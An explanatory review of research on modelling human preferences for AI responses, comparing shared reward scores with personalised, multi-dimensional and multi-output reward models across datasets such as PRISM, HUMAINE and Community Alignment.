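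Developers could also record how long people take to choose. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) models how response times relate to the strength of preferences, and recovers the population's average preference without knowing who made each choice. Standard datasets don't yet include response times. Slow reading and distraction would also affect these times, so the method depends on how well its model of decision-making fits people reading long answers.

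### Choosing the number of dimensions

An extra dimension almost always improves the fit to the choices a model trains on, even if it captures only noise. Researchers therefore set some choices aside, train models with one, two, three or more dimensions on the rest, and check which model best predicts the choices they set aside. A common measure is the average reward-model penalty, −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the choice the person made.

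In the original example, a single score predicts 50% for everybody and has an average penalty of 0.69. A two-dimensional model with each rater's true weights predicts 73% or 27% and has a penalty of 0.58. But if the model is fitted to only a few choices from each rater, it may exaggerate their preferences. If it predicts 95% and 5% instead, its penalty rises to 0.84, and the single score predicts better even though people use two dimensions. Held-out prediction therefore measures how many dimensions the data can support, which may be fewer than people use.

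The test also depends on which choices researchers hold out. Chen and colleagues distinguish new pairs judged by people in the training data from pairs judged by new people. For new people, the model first uses some of their choices to estimate their weights. Without those choices, it must use the average weights, and in this example it would predict 50% for everyone, as the single score does. A developer who tests only on choices that aren't linked to the people who made them could wrongly conclude that the second dimension is useless.

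Weight vectors differ in length as well as direction, so a two-dimensional model may beat a single shared score merely by accounting for how careless each rater is. A fair comparison therefore also gives the one-score model a consistency, c_j, for each rater j.

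## How much do people differ in what they approve of?

Two people may choose different responses because they care about different things or because one of them read carelessly. Only stable differences are evidence against a single score shared by everybody, because no model can predict carelessness. Researchers have looked for stable differences between demographic groups and between individuals.

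### Age, politics and ethnicity

HUMAINE's main study had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 AI models. Petrova and colleagues recruited them in 22 groups defined by age, ethnicity or political affiliation, with between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons per group. Their hierarchical model gives each AI model a general score, then adds adjustments for the rater's age group, ethnicity and politics. The researchers then measured how far, on average, an AI model's rank in one group differed from its overall rank:

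| Characteristic | Average shift in rank |
|---|---|
| Age | 2.8 places |
| Political affiliation | 1.5 places |
| Ethnicity | 1.3 places |

If a group's ranking of 28 models were unrelated to the overall ranking, the average shift would be about 9.3 places. Even people of different ages therefore agree on much of the ranking. The shifts may exaggerate the differences, because many of the lower-ranked models are nearly tied and a small change in score can move a model several places. But near-ties affect the shifts for all three characteristics, so they probably don't explain why the average shift for age is about twice the others.

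Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led most consistently. It ranked first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best, and first among older people in both the US and the UK. But Americans aged 18 to 34 ranked Mistral's Magistral Medium first. Magistral ranked second among young people in the UK, fifth among Americans over 55, and tenth among British people over 55. Older people also declared ties more often overall, at 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

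Some of the differences between age groups may come from the topics they discussed. Participants picked their own topics, and the statistical model doesn't adjust for topic. If older people ask more about health and younger people more about technology, the rankings could differ by age even if everybody valued the same qualities.

Group averages also hide differences within groups. Suppose half the people in every age group like long answers and the other half like short ones. All the age groups would then rank the AI models identically, despite the split within each group. HUMAINE's statistical model estimates the same AI scores for any two people who match on age group, ethnicity and politics. Because it adds together a separate adjustment for each of these traits, it also can't represent a preference found only among, say, young conservatives.

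### Judgments of harm

For *PLURIHARMS*, Li and colleagues asked 100 Americans to rate how harmful 150 prompts were. Men, liberals and more educated people gave somewhat lower ratings, and people with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones, but such characteristics accounted for very little of the variance in the ratings.

A person's own ratings were much more informative. The researchers showed GPT-4.1 ratings of 100 prompts and had it predict how each person would rate the other 50:

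| What GPT-4.1 saw | Average error on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No ratings | 26.3 points |
| The group's average ratings | 25.4 points |
| The person's own ratings | 19.6 points |

Average ratings hardly helped, perhaps because the model could already predict the typical view well. The person's own ratings cut the remaining error by nearly a quarter.

Some of that improvement may come from differences in how people use the scale. If one person rates two prompts 40 and 60 and another rates them 60 and 80, they agree about which is worse. Predicting 50 and 70 for both people would make every prediction wrong by 10 points, and examples of each person's ratings could remove that error entirely. This difference would disappear in a pairwise comparison. The participants also judged prompts rather than responses, so the study doesn't show how often they would choose different responses.

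### How consistent are people with themselves?

A person's inconsistency limits how well anyone can predict their choices. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, a paper from Google DeepMind, describe the possible benefit of personal scores as a game. Let z be the chance that a particular person chooses response A over B, and m the average of z across the population. A player who doesn't know who is choosing can be right at most max(m, 1 − m) of the time. A player who knows each person's z can be right as often as the average of max(z, 1 − z). Two populations with the same pooled choices can give very different results:

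| Population | Best shared prediction | Best personal prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody chooses A 70% of the time | 70% | 70% |
| 70% of people always choose A, 30% always choose B | 70% | 100% |

Researchers have to ask the same people twice to tell these populations apart, but few preference datasets include repeated questions. In the small study of assistants' memory, people repeated their earlier choice in 68% of cases, which implies that predictions of one person's choices can be at most 68% to 80% accurate. The limit is 80% if every pair is equally clear, and 68% if some pairs have an obvious winner and people choose at random between the rest.

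The same arithmetic applies to agreement between people. Annotators in the BeaverTails dataset agreed on the more helpful response 62.4% of the time, so a perfect shared score would predict a person's choice correctly in 62% to 75% of cases. If this 62.4% and the earlier 68% applied to the same people, and every pair were equally clear, perfect personal predictions would beat perfect shared ones by about five points. This is only an illustration, because the two studies used different responses and questions, and the 68% figure has a standard error of at least 5 points. But it shows that people can disagree often even when personal scores would predict their choices little better than a shared score.

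Better measurements exist for faces. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalysed data from 1,682 people who arranged photographs so that faces with similar apparent personalities were close together. Two halves of the same person's arrangements correlated at only about 0.31. The average of other people's arrangements correlated with a person's new ones at 0.295, and using a model to adjust that average to the person raised the correlation to 0.338.

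Other people's judgments therefore predicted a person's choices almost as well as a limited sample of that person's own judgments did, because averaging over many people cancels out individual errors. Better prediction was still possible, since if two equally noisy halves correlate at 0.31, a perfect record of the person's stable opinions would correlate with either half at roughly √0.31, or 0.56.

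### Fitting weights to real people

The most direct test is whether a model with separate weights for each person predicts new choices better than a shared score does. A common measure is accuracy, the share of choices in which the person picked the response with the higher predicted score. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher score, so differences in how consistently people choose can't alone give personal weights an advantage.

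*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) uses low-rank reward modelling, a version of the weight-vector model. It learns a set of basis scores for each response, and each person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. For a new person, the basis scores stay fixed and the model learns only the weights. The shared-score model in the comparison starts from the same 4,096 numbers describing each response.

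Bose and colleagues tested the method on two datasets of real people. The first contains choices between summaries of Reddit posts by 40 paid workers, half of whom they held back as new people. The second is PRISM, from which they used 1,286 participants, again holding back half. PAL, the ideal-point model from Chen and colleagues, also has results on the Reddit data. The last column below shows how much of the personal model's advantage over guessing the shared score already achieves:

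| Test | Shared score | Personal weights | Part achieved by the shared score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, PAL with five prototypes | 59.3% | 59.7% | 96% |
| Reddit, LoRe, 150 comparisons per training worker | 63.7% | 66.5% | 83% |
| Reddit, LoRe, 100 comparisons per training worker | 60.0% | 65.6% | 64% |
| PRISM, LoRe | 62.5% | 71.0% | 60% |

On Reddit, the advantage of personal weights shrinks as the training data grow. With 50% more comparisons, the shared score improved by 3.7 points and LoRe by only 0.9. PAL's lead over the shared score fell from 4.5 points to 0.4 in the same tests. Some of LoRe's lead in the smaller test seems to come from making better use of scarce data rather than from differences between people. Each worker had made about 4,000 comparisons, so researchers could check whether the remaining gap closes with more data.

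In PAL's own test, using five prototypes instead of one raised accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and ten prototypes did slightly worse than five. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the data were collected. The workers followed strict instructions, and the project kept only those who agreed well enough with its researchers. This screening removed differences of opinion that the model might otherwise have learned.

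PRISM's participants were free to follow their own tastes, and LoRe's gain on their data is large. For new people, accuracy rose from 61.0% with the shared score to 71.0% with personal weights, even though the model had on average fewer than four comparisons from each person. Two other personal methods did worse than the shared score on the same people. PAL reached 59.0%, and a method that infers a hidden code for each person reached 58.2%.

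Four choices could reveal that much if people fell into a few sharply different types. Suppose two equally common types prefer opposite responses in 63% of pairs, and everyone follows their type 80% of the time. A shared score would predict 61% of choices correctly, and guessing each person's type from four choices would raise that to about 74%. So LoRe's result is possible, but it requires strong and simple differences that the other two methods failed to find in new people.

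Each PRISM participant also held their own conversations, so differences between people are mixed with differences between their prompts. Someone who asks mostly about politics may appear to have unusual values only because political questions call for different answers. A shared model that handled prompts better might capture some of the same gain. Researchers could check this by having many people judge the same responses.

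Later methods haven't settled the question, partly because they use much the same data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) also tests on 40 Reddit workers and 1,287 PRISM participants. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses people from PRISM and Arena, and reports average gains of 2.77% with a smaller language model and 1.99% with a larger one. But those gains are measured against the best earlier personalized method, so they don't show how much personal weights add to a shared score.

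### What simulated people can show

Much of the evidence for personal scores comes from simulated people. Barreto and colleagues computed 13 features of each response in UltraFeedback, such as length and number of adverbs. Each simulated person either liked or disliked each feature, which allows 8,192 different people. If likes and dislikes are equally common, every person has an exact opposite, so a shared score can do no better than guessing.

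Their reward-feature model has the same form as LoRe. With 32 learned dimensions and ten choices from each of 500 new simulated people, it predicted about 70% of their choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. The reward-feature model needed at least 32 dimensions to work well for mixed populations, even though 13 features generated all the choices. So the number of dimensions that gives the best predictions is a poor estimate of how many qualities people care about.

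A second experiment used existing reward models in place of people. Each model had learned from human choices, but it represents an average over many raters. Barreto and colleagues kept only the pairs on which at least three of the eight or ten reward models disagreed with the majority. On those pairs, reward features matched or beat a shared score in most cases. The filter makes sense for testing whether the method can learn from disagreement, but it raises disagreement well above its usual level.

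The other methods also do well when researchers build differences in taste into the data. Chen and colleagues added colour filters to pairs of images and gave two simulated groups opposite tastes in colour. Accuracy rose from 75.4% with a shared score to 95.2% with PAL. In LoRe's simulation, each person's score was a weighted sum of ten reward models' scores. The gain was 7.4 points when most people each followed a single reward model, but only 2.8 points when their weights were more alike.

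These experiments show that the methods can detect the kinds of differences the researchers built in. That makes PAL's tiny gain on real Reddit workers more informative, since the model found groups when they existed. But the size of a gain in a simulation depends on how much disagreement the researchers put in, so it can't be used to estimate how much real people differ.

### When the responses are too similar

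People can't reveal a preference if none of the responses offers what they want. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of people struggling with a loss. One may want a reply that draws on their faith, and another a secular one. If the model writes only secular replies, both will choose among those, and their choices will look alike.

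The researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India to see how much people differ when they have real alternatives. Each person picked one of four responses to each of 20 everyday prompts. For most prompts, two of the responses expressed opposite values and a third was balanced. The values came from two dimensions in research on world cultures: traditional versus secular-rational, and survival (an emphasis on economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

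People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression values. But 21 language models answering in English clustered at the secular-rational and self-expression end. Only 41% of American participants fell within the region the models covered. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four responses from the same model expressed traditional values, or none expressed survival values.

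Some of the spread among people must be error, because each person's position on a dimension is based on at most about seven choices. If people picked at random among the three written responses, their scores on a scale from 0 to 1 would also average near the middle, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, and some people would still appear in each of the four corners of the graph. The survey is strong evidence that models offer a narrow range of responses, but the raw spread overstates how much individuals differ.

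Zhang and colleagues then tested whether PRISM's responses were varied enough to teach a model different values. They replaced the participants' choices with those of an AI judge that always favoured one value, such as traditional over secular-rational. Language models trained on these choices barely changed, and their responses after training beat their earlier ones on that value only about half the time. When the researchers replaced PRISM's responses with sets that a model had written to represent diverse values, the win rate rose to around 70% to 90%. Since the judge's preferences were the same both times, the original responses must have been too similar.

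PRISM may therefore underestimate how much people differ in these values, though people can still disagree about length, tone and other qualities that do vary in its responses. The researchers' dataset, Community Alignment, should allow a better test. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people, with a median of 67 per person, compared with 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 of its prompts, at least ten people judged the responses. However, the responses in each set were written to differ from one another, so people may disagree about them more than they would about an assistant's usual responses.

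### Different weights or opposite tastes?

Two people can differ because one cares more than the other about a quality that both like, or because one likes what the other dislikes. Higashi compared these possibilities in ten public datasets, in which about 20,000 people judged faces, artworks, photographs and jokes. In the simplest model, everyone makes the same judgments. In the next, people can weight shared dimensions differently but never reverse one. A more flexible model also allows reversals. Higashi tested each model on people outside its training data.

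In one dataset, 2,501 people rated the attractiveness of 102 faces. Fitting personal weights to 20 of each person's ratings raised the correlation with their other ratings from 0.590 to 0.622, and allowing reversals brought no clear improvement. People agreed less about artworks. With 100 ratings from each person, personal weights raised the correlation from 0.432 to 0.554, and allowing reversals raised it to 0.575. The dimension that separated people most ran roughly from abstract to figurative art, and 28% of raters preferred the opposite end from the population as a whole.

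People's weights formed a single continuous spread that extended past zero, so those 28% were not a separate group. The result also depended on who was judging. When 129 students in Japan and China rated some of the same artworks, personal weights improved the correlation by only 0.028. People's fitted weights revealed little about their age or sex, which is another reason not to treat demographic averages as a measure of how much individuals differ.

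The distinction determines which choices between AI responses a shared score can get wrong. If everybody gives accuracy and clarity positive weights, a response that is better on both is better for everybody, and people can disagree only when one response is more accurate and the other clearer. If some people like jokes and others dislike them, adding a joke will please some and annoy others even when nothing else changes. Accuracy probably resembles the face data, and humour or formality the art data, but none of Higashi's datasets includes AI responses.

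### A small average gain can hide a minority

The results on real people suggest that one shared score captures most of what developers can currently predict. Its advantage over guessing is 60% to 96% as large as that of personal models. Much of the remaining disagreement is probably error, and HUMAINE's groups mostly agree on which models are good. A shared score also needs no information about the user and avoids the risk of learning someone's tastes from a few careless choices.

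*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that a shared score serves an average user who may not exist. If 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training favours directness. The problem grows with the number of qualities. If people split 60–40 on each of three unrelated qualities, only 22% will be in the majority on all three, and 6% will be in the minority every time.

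The value survey and the art ratings each have a single peak, and most people in the value survey are near the middle. Gârbacea instead pictures people in separate clusters, with the average in a sparse region between them. Noise in the survey could blur two clusters into one, but there is no clear sign that the average user represents nobody. Even with a single peak, many people can be far from it, and a shared score serves them badly.

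Average accuracy is a poor measure of how well a shared score fits people in a minority. Suppose 90% of the population share one set of preferences, the other 10% have exactly opposite ones, and everybody follows their own preferences 80% of the time. A shared score that fits the majority would predict 74% of choices correctly, and perfect personal scores would predict 80%. The average gain is only six percentage points, but for people in the minority, accuracy rises from 20% to 80%.

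Developers can respond to these differences without giving every user a different assistant. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) fits LoRe-style weights to simulated people and uses each person's scores to cast votes on candidate responses. The voting rule is explicit, so developers can inspect it and change how much influence a minority has. If they train on pooled choices instead, the Borda count determines that influence.

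To find out whether a shared score predicts a minority's choices poorly, developers would have to measure its accuracy separately for each person. With four test comparisons, one person's accuracy has a standard error of up to 25 percentage points, which is too large for this purpose. With 67 comparisons, the median in Community Alignment, the error falls to about 6 points, which is small enough to distinguish someone whose choices the score predicts correctly 74% of the time from someone whose choices it predicts correctly only 20% of the time.

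## Can several dimensions be recovered from single choices?

Most preference datasets consist of pairs of responses, with a label for the one that somebody preferred. They contain no ratings of separate attributes and often no record of who made the choice. Two methods still look for several dimensions in such data by studying how the two responses in each pair differ.

A single choice is ambiguous because the responses differ in many ways. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. The choice fits a preference for small classes as well as a preference for universities that come earlier in the alphabet, though we assume the student wanted small classes.

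### Components of the differences

The first method, Decomposed Reward Models, comes from Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*. It builds on the last step of a reward model, which computes a response's score as r = w · φ. Here φ is the response's embedding, a list of 2,048 numbers in the small model Gemma-2B, and w is a list of weights. Ordinary training finds one w. Luo and colleagues find many:

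1. Compute the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses in about 550,000 pairs, some labelled by people and some by GPT-4.
2. Subtract one from the other in each pair: z = φ_chosen − φ_rejected.
3. Apply principal component analysis to the differences. The components are the weighted sums whose variances are the eigenvalues, in order from largest to smallest.
4. Use each component's weights as a w of its own, which gives a separate score.

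This procedure makes almost no use of people's choices. If we swap the chosen and rejected responses in a pair, z becomes −z, but the analysis uses products of the numbers in z, which stay the same when every number changes sign. Suppose responses differ more in length (variance 9) than in accuracy (variance 1). The first component will be length and the second accuracy, even if people care only about accuracy. The components also can't show whether people prefer long or short answers, so someone has to use the choices to pick each component's direction.

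Luo and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that ordinary training also tends towards these components. When the score gaps are small, the best weights approximately satisfy:

½ × (average of z) − ¼ × Σw − 2λw = 0

Σ is the table of average products that the component analysis uses, and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. The argument assumes that the average of z is zero, which removes the first term, and it leaves the constant in the second term unspecified. That constant is −¼, so without the first term the only solution is w = 0, which gives every response the same score. The average of z measures how chosen responses differ from rejected ones, so the assumption removes the information that training needs.

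We therefore need experiments to find out whether the components match people's preferences. They might, partly because Luo and colleagues mostly took their embeddings from existing reward models. A reward model has already learned from preference data, so the largest differences between its embeddings may well be ones that people care about.

Variance is still a poor guide to importance. Wojtowicz and colleagues had a language model propose named dimensions, such as social harmony and emotional depth, ten for moral dilemmas and ten for films. These captured 58% as much variance as the ten best components for dilemmas and 47% as much for films. Yet the named dimensions predicted the choices of about 900 people slightly better than the components did for dilemmas, and about as well for films. For AI responses, 15 named dimensions captured 6.2% of the variance, but the researchers didn't test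 how well those dimensions predict people's choices.

### How much of the improvement is luck?

On RewardBench, the first Gemma-2B component picked the better response 73.5% of the time. A single score trained on the same pairs managed 73.3%. Other components did much better than the single score on particular qualities, as the first two columns of figures show:

| Quality | Single trained score | Best of 100 components | Components weighted with five examples | Random directions weighted with five examples |
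|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 97.5% | 90.7% |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 78.9% | 71.3% |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 87.1% | 78.2% |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 95.3% | 92.0% |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 90.7% |

Luo and colleagues picked the best component for each quality using the test results, and some of the tests have little more than 80 items. With 80 items, the accuracy of random guessing has a standard error of 5.6 points, and the best of 100 sets of random guesses would be right about 64% of the time. The humour result is far too high to be luck. The user-friendliness result is less certain, because if every component were really right 68% of the time, the best of 100 would reach about 80% by chance.

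A second experiment avoids this problem. For each quality, the researchers used five examples to weight the 100 components, and repeated this with 20 sets of examples. Average accuracy across the five qualities rose from 71.4% with the single score to 90.0% with the weighted components. But the single score did not use the five examples. When the researchers weighted 100 random directions in the same way, accuracy reached 84.8%. So about 72% of the gain came from having examples and many directions to choose from, and the rest came from the components themselves. With a larger reward model, Llama3-8B, the components raised accuracy from 84.4% to 93.1%, and the better of two kinds of random direction accounted for about a third of that gain.

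The qualities don't correspond to separate dimensions either. The same component was best for humour and tied for best for user-friendliness, and the weights for storytelling and humour correlated at about 0.87.

These tests also don't involve real users' tastes. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) created them for *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* by having GPT-4 Turbo write two responses to each prompt and two criteria that favour opposite responses. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The first response is better if the criterion is nutrition and history, and the second is better if it is economics. Without the criterion, nine models were right 49% to 52% of the time. People who saw the criterion agreed with 97 of 100 labels, so the labels are sound, but they show which response is funnier or more rigorous, not how many people want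 jokes or rigour. The humour component can evidently detect humour, which is useful for serving someone who wants it, but this doesn't show that humour is a dimension of approval.

### Measurable and expressed preferences

The second method, from Movva, Milli and colleagues' *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed preferences. Measurable preferences are the features that vary between the two responses in a dataset's pairs, and expressed preferences are the features that predict which response people chose. If every response in a dataset is secular, for example, the data can't show whether anybody would prefer a religious one. By these definitions, Luo and colleagues' components describe measurable preferences.

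To find the measurable preferences, Movva and colleagues subtract the two responses' embeddings and train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This network has to reconstruct each difference from a few active features. It has 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if response A has more of it and negative if B does. For each feature, a language model describes what the pairs with large values have in common, such as "uses emojis". A second language model then uses that description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the labels correlate significantly with the feature's values.

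On average, 19.6 of the 32 features passed this test, compared with 4.9 of 32 principal components. A principal component can mix several qualities that vary together, whereas the sparse method favours sets of features in which a few are enough to describe a given pair.

The method uses the choices only in its last step, where a logistic regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of winning, with length held constant. Annotators' written explanations give some support to the features. In 5,000 comparisons with such explanations, 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random.

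A feature can strongly affect choices without reflecting a deeply held value. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's win rate by 34 percentage points, although 75% of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Judging by the examples, people were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. Someone who wanted ideas for a formal outfit got advice about renting clothes to protect the environment, and someone who wanted to build a website got advice about green hosting. A reward model trained on these choices might still learn to penalise mentions of sustainability where the topic is relevant.

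The features that appear also depend on which responses participants are shown. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 different models, and its features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with a question at all. Community Alignment's responses came from one model that had to write four responses with diverse values, and its features mostly concern content, such as luxury, tradition or community.

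### How well do the features predict choices?

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They report predictions for five of them as AUC. This is the chance that, given one pair that A won and one that B won, the model considers A the likelier winner in the first. Guessing scores 0.5. The last column shows how much of a reward model's advantage over guessing the features achieve:

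| Dataset | 32 sparse features | Reward model | Part achieved by the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.766 | 67% |

The features do worst on Anthropic's data, perhaps because they describe only the responses. Raters want the model to do what the user asks in ordinary conversations but not in harmful ones, and a regression that ignores the prompt has to give compliance the same weight in both.

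The researchers chose 32 features because that number gave clear descriptions without much repetition, so these results don't show that approval has 32 dimensions. When they allowed 128 features on Community Alignment, the number of distinct, well-described features rose from 24 to 72, though across the datasets the extra features didn't improve predictions. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the work, reports that five to ten concepts account for much of the predictable signal in six datasets.

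### Many features can still make one score

A regression on 32 features is a weighted sum, like the one of helpfulness and harmlessness but with more terms. If the coefficients are the same for everyone, each response has one total score and the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly. Finding 32 features that predict choices is therefore not evidence against a single score, because the weighted features add up to that score. The same is true of the features that *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) identifies inside a reward model, such as one for ethical considerations.

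The method of Movva and colleagues departs slightly from the Bradley-Terry model because the autoencoder sets small values to zero. Suppose the cutoff is 1, and response A is 0.7 units more formal than B, which is 0.7 units more formal than C. The method then records a formality difference of zero between A and B and between B and C, but 1.4 between A and C, so the first two differences don't sum to the third. The autoencoder causes this departure, so it isn't evidence about how people choose.

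To count against a shared score, the coefficients have to differ between people, or between settings in a way that the prompt can't explain.

### Opposite verdicts on refusals

The datasets differ most strikingly on refusals. On Arena, refusing the user's request lowered a response's win rate by 31 percentage points, the largest effect of any feature. In Anthropic's data, going along with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing lowered the win rate by 14 points, and in PKU-SafeRLHF a similar feature lowered it by 34.

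Arena's voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers may want different things, but they also answered different questions. Arena's voters choose whichever response they like better. In the harmlessness task, Anthropic's crowdworkers had to pick the more harmful response, which then counted as the loser. The same person could vote for a violent story on Arena because they had asked for one, and pick that story as the more harmful response for Anthropic, so their two labels would conflict even though their opinion of the story hadn't changed.

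The prompts also differ, and a reward model that takes the prompt as input could learn to penalise refusals of one kind of request and reward refusals of another. Opposite coefficients therefore rule out one fixed weight on refusal, but not necessarily a shared score. To rule out a shared score, people would have to give opposite verdicts on the same responses to the same prompt.

People also react differently to different kinds of refusal. In a user study, *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial compliance the least negative. A coefficient for "refuses" averages over these differences, so its value depends on how the models in a dataset tend to refuse.

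Jokes and tone can be compared more directly, because Movva and colleagues had a language model label the same features in 10,000 response pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made a response more likely to be chosen on Reddit and Arena but less likely in Anthropic's data. An informal tone also helped on Arena, but in PRISM it had the largest negative effect of any feature. Developers who combine these datasets train one score on conflicting preference labels, whatever the cause.

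They can also choose which side a reward model should favor. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels of the 1,000 Arena pairs in which people had most clearly preferred an unsafe response to a refusal. A reward model trained on the original data got 8.9% of RewardBench 2's safety items right, where guessing would get 25%. Training on the changed data raised this to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other tasks. The model still gives a single score, but that score no longer measures what Arena's voters approve of.

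### Coefficients for each person

Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate separate coefficients for each annotator. They then estimated how much the coefficients really vary between people, after allowing for the error in each estimate. The last column below shows how many people have the opposite preference from the average. Movva and colleagues report the first figure, and the others follow if the coefficients form a bell curve:

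| Feature | Average coefficient | Standard deviation between people | People with the opposite preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of lists | −0.37 | 0.42 | 18% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Concrete suggestions without ethical or political critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |

The 18% who prefer prose are evidence against one score for everybody, because careless choices would shrink a person's coefficients towards zero but wouldn't reverse their sign. The pattern also looks stable, since two random halves of the annotators gave similar rankings of which features divide people most (a correlation of 0.77). But people wrote their own prompts, so someone may favour prose because they mostly ask for personal advice, while someone else may favour lists because they ask for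 travel plans.

Personal coefficients improved predictions only slightly. With 16 conversations from each person, AUC on new conversations rose by up to 1.1 points. The researchers personalized only the coefficient for prose, since tailoring political content to each user could create echo chambers. Even a perfect adjustment to that coefficient couldn't add much to the average, because formatting matters only in some pairs and most people agree about it. Studies of low-rank models, which let many weights vary at once, have reported larger gains.

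None of this would have been possible with anonymous choices. Saravanan and colleagues showed that such choices can't separate lasting disagreement from inconsistency. A minority that prefers prose could look the same in the pooled data as a population in which everybody has a weaker preference for lists. A developer should give some users prose in the first case but give everybody lists in the second.

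## Do reward models with several outputs predict people better?

If people judge responses on several dimensions, a reward model with a separate output for each might predict their choices better. Such models beat ordinary reward models on some tests. But most of them combine their outputs into a single number per response, and they can score higher for reasons unrelated to how many dimensions people's approval has.

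### From several outputs to one number

The simplest design learns from ratings instead of choices. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues gave a language model five outputs, which predict a response's ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Training reduces the squared error of each prediction, which is 0.25 if the model predicts 2.5 and the rating is 3. Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, which can be compared only between responses to the same prompt, these outputs use the same 0-to-4 scale for every prompt, so a developer can discard every response with a predicted helpfulness below 3. To rank responses by overall quality, the developer still has to choose a weight for each output and add up the weighted outputs.

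*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 outputs, including ones for honesty, safety and verbosity. A small extra network, called a gate, takes only the prompt as input and produces 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The final score is the weighted sum of the outputs. The gate should put more weight on safety when a prompt could easily lead to an unsafe response, and more on helpfulness when the prompt is a maths question.

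Most of the outputs rise with verbosity, so the researchers subtract a multiple of the verbosity score from each one, chosen to make the result uncorrelated with verbosity in a reference dataset. This also removes any part of the correlation that is justified, for example because longer answers are more complete.

*reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for examining reward models, warns that because of ArmoRM's gate, no single internal direction represents its overall score for every prompt. But two responses to the same prompt always get the same weights, so each has one total, and ArmoRM can't represent a preference cycle.

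*VRM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also infers the weights from the prompt, but gives them a probability distribution instead of fixed values. To guide the weights, it uses GPT-4's attribute ratings of the preferred response, assuming that the highly rated attributes are the ones that mattered to the judge. But if both responses are perfectly honest and one is more helpful, the winner may get its highest rating for honesty even though helpfulness decided the choice. VRM's final output is again one Bradley-Terry score.

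Safe RLHF keeps helpfulness and harmlessness apart for longer. Dai and colleagues train a reward model on judgments of helpfulness and a separate cost model on judgments of harm. The cost model also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or unsafe, as *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) explains. These labels give the cost a natural zero, which comparisons alone can't do. The goal is the highest average reward that keeps the average cost at or below a limit, d. In the notation of *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training maximises the average of:

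r − λ × (c − d)

where r is a response's reward, c is its cost, and λ is the weight on the cost. λ rises while the average cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. At each step, the assistant trains on one number, but the trade-off inside that number keeps changing.

### Five outputs against one on the same responses

Models with several outputs usually learn from different data than models with one, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. HelpSteer2-Preference avoids most of this problem because the same raters scored both responses on five attributes and then chose between them. Wang and colleagues used these data to train versions of one 70-billion-parameter language model and tested them on RewardBench:

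| What the model learned from | Outputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of all five attributes | 5 | 92.4% |
| Ratings of helpfulness only | 1 | 93.0% |
| Choices, with ordinary Bradley-Terry training | 1 | 91.5% |
| Choices, weighted by strength of preference | 1 | 92.7% |
| Ratings of helpfulness, then weighted choices | 1 | 93.7% |

RewardBench has 2,985 items, so each figure has a standard error of about half a point. The five-output model is therefore indistinguishable from the helpfulness-only model. Wang and colleagues point out that a single output is also simpler, because nobody has to choose weights and the objectives can't conflict.

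Accuracy rose from 91.5% to 92.7% when training also used how strongly raters preferred the winning response, which is more information about the same single dimension. In the weighted version, the penalty for a wrong prediction counts once if the rater called the winner "slightly better", twice for "better" and three times for "much better". The best model in the table combines two kinds of label but has only one output at each stage. Extrapolating its training slightly further raised its accuracy to 94.1%.

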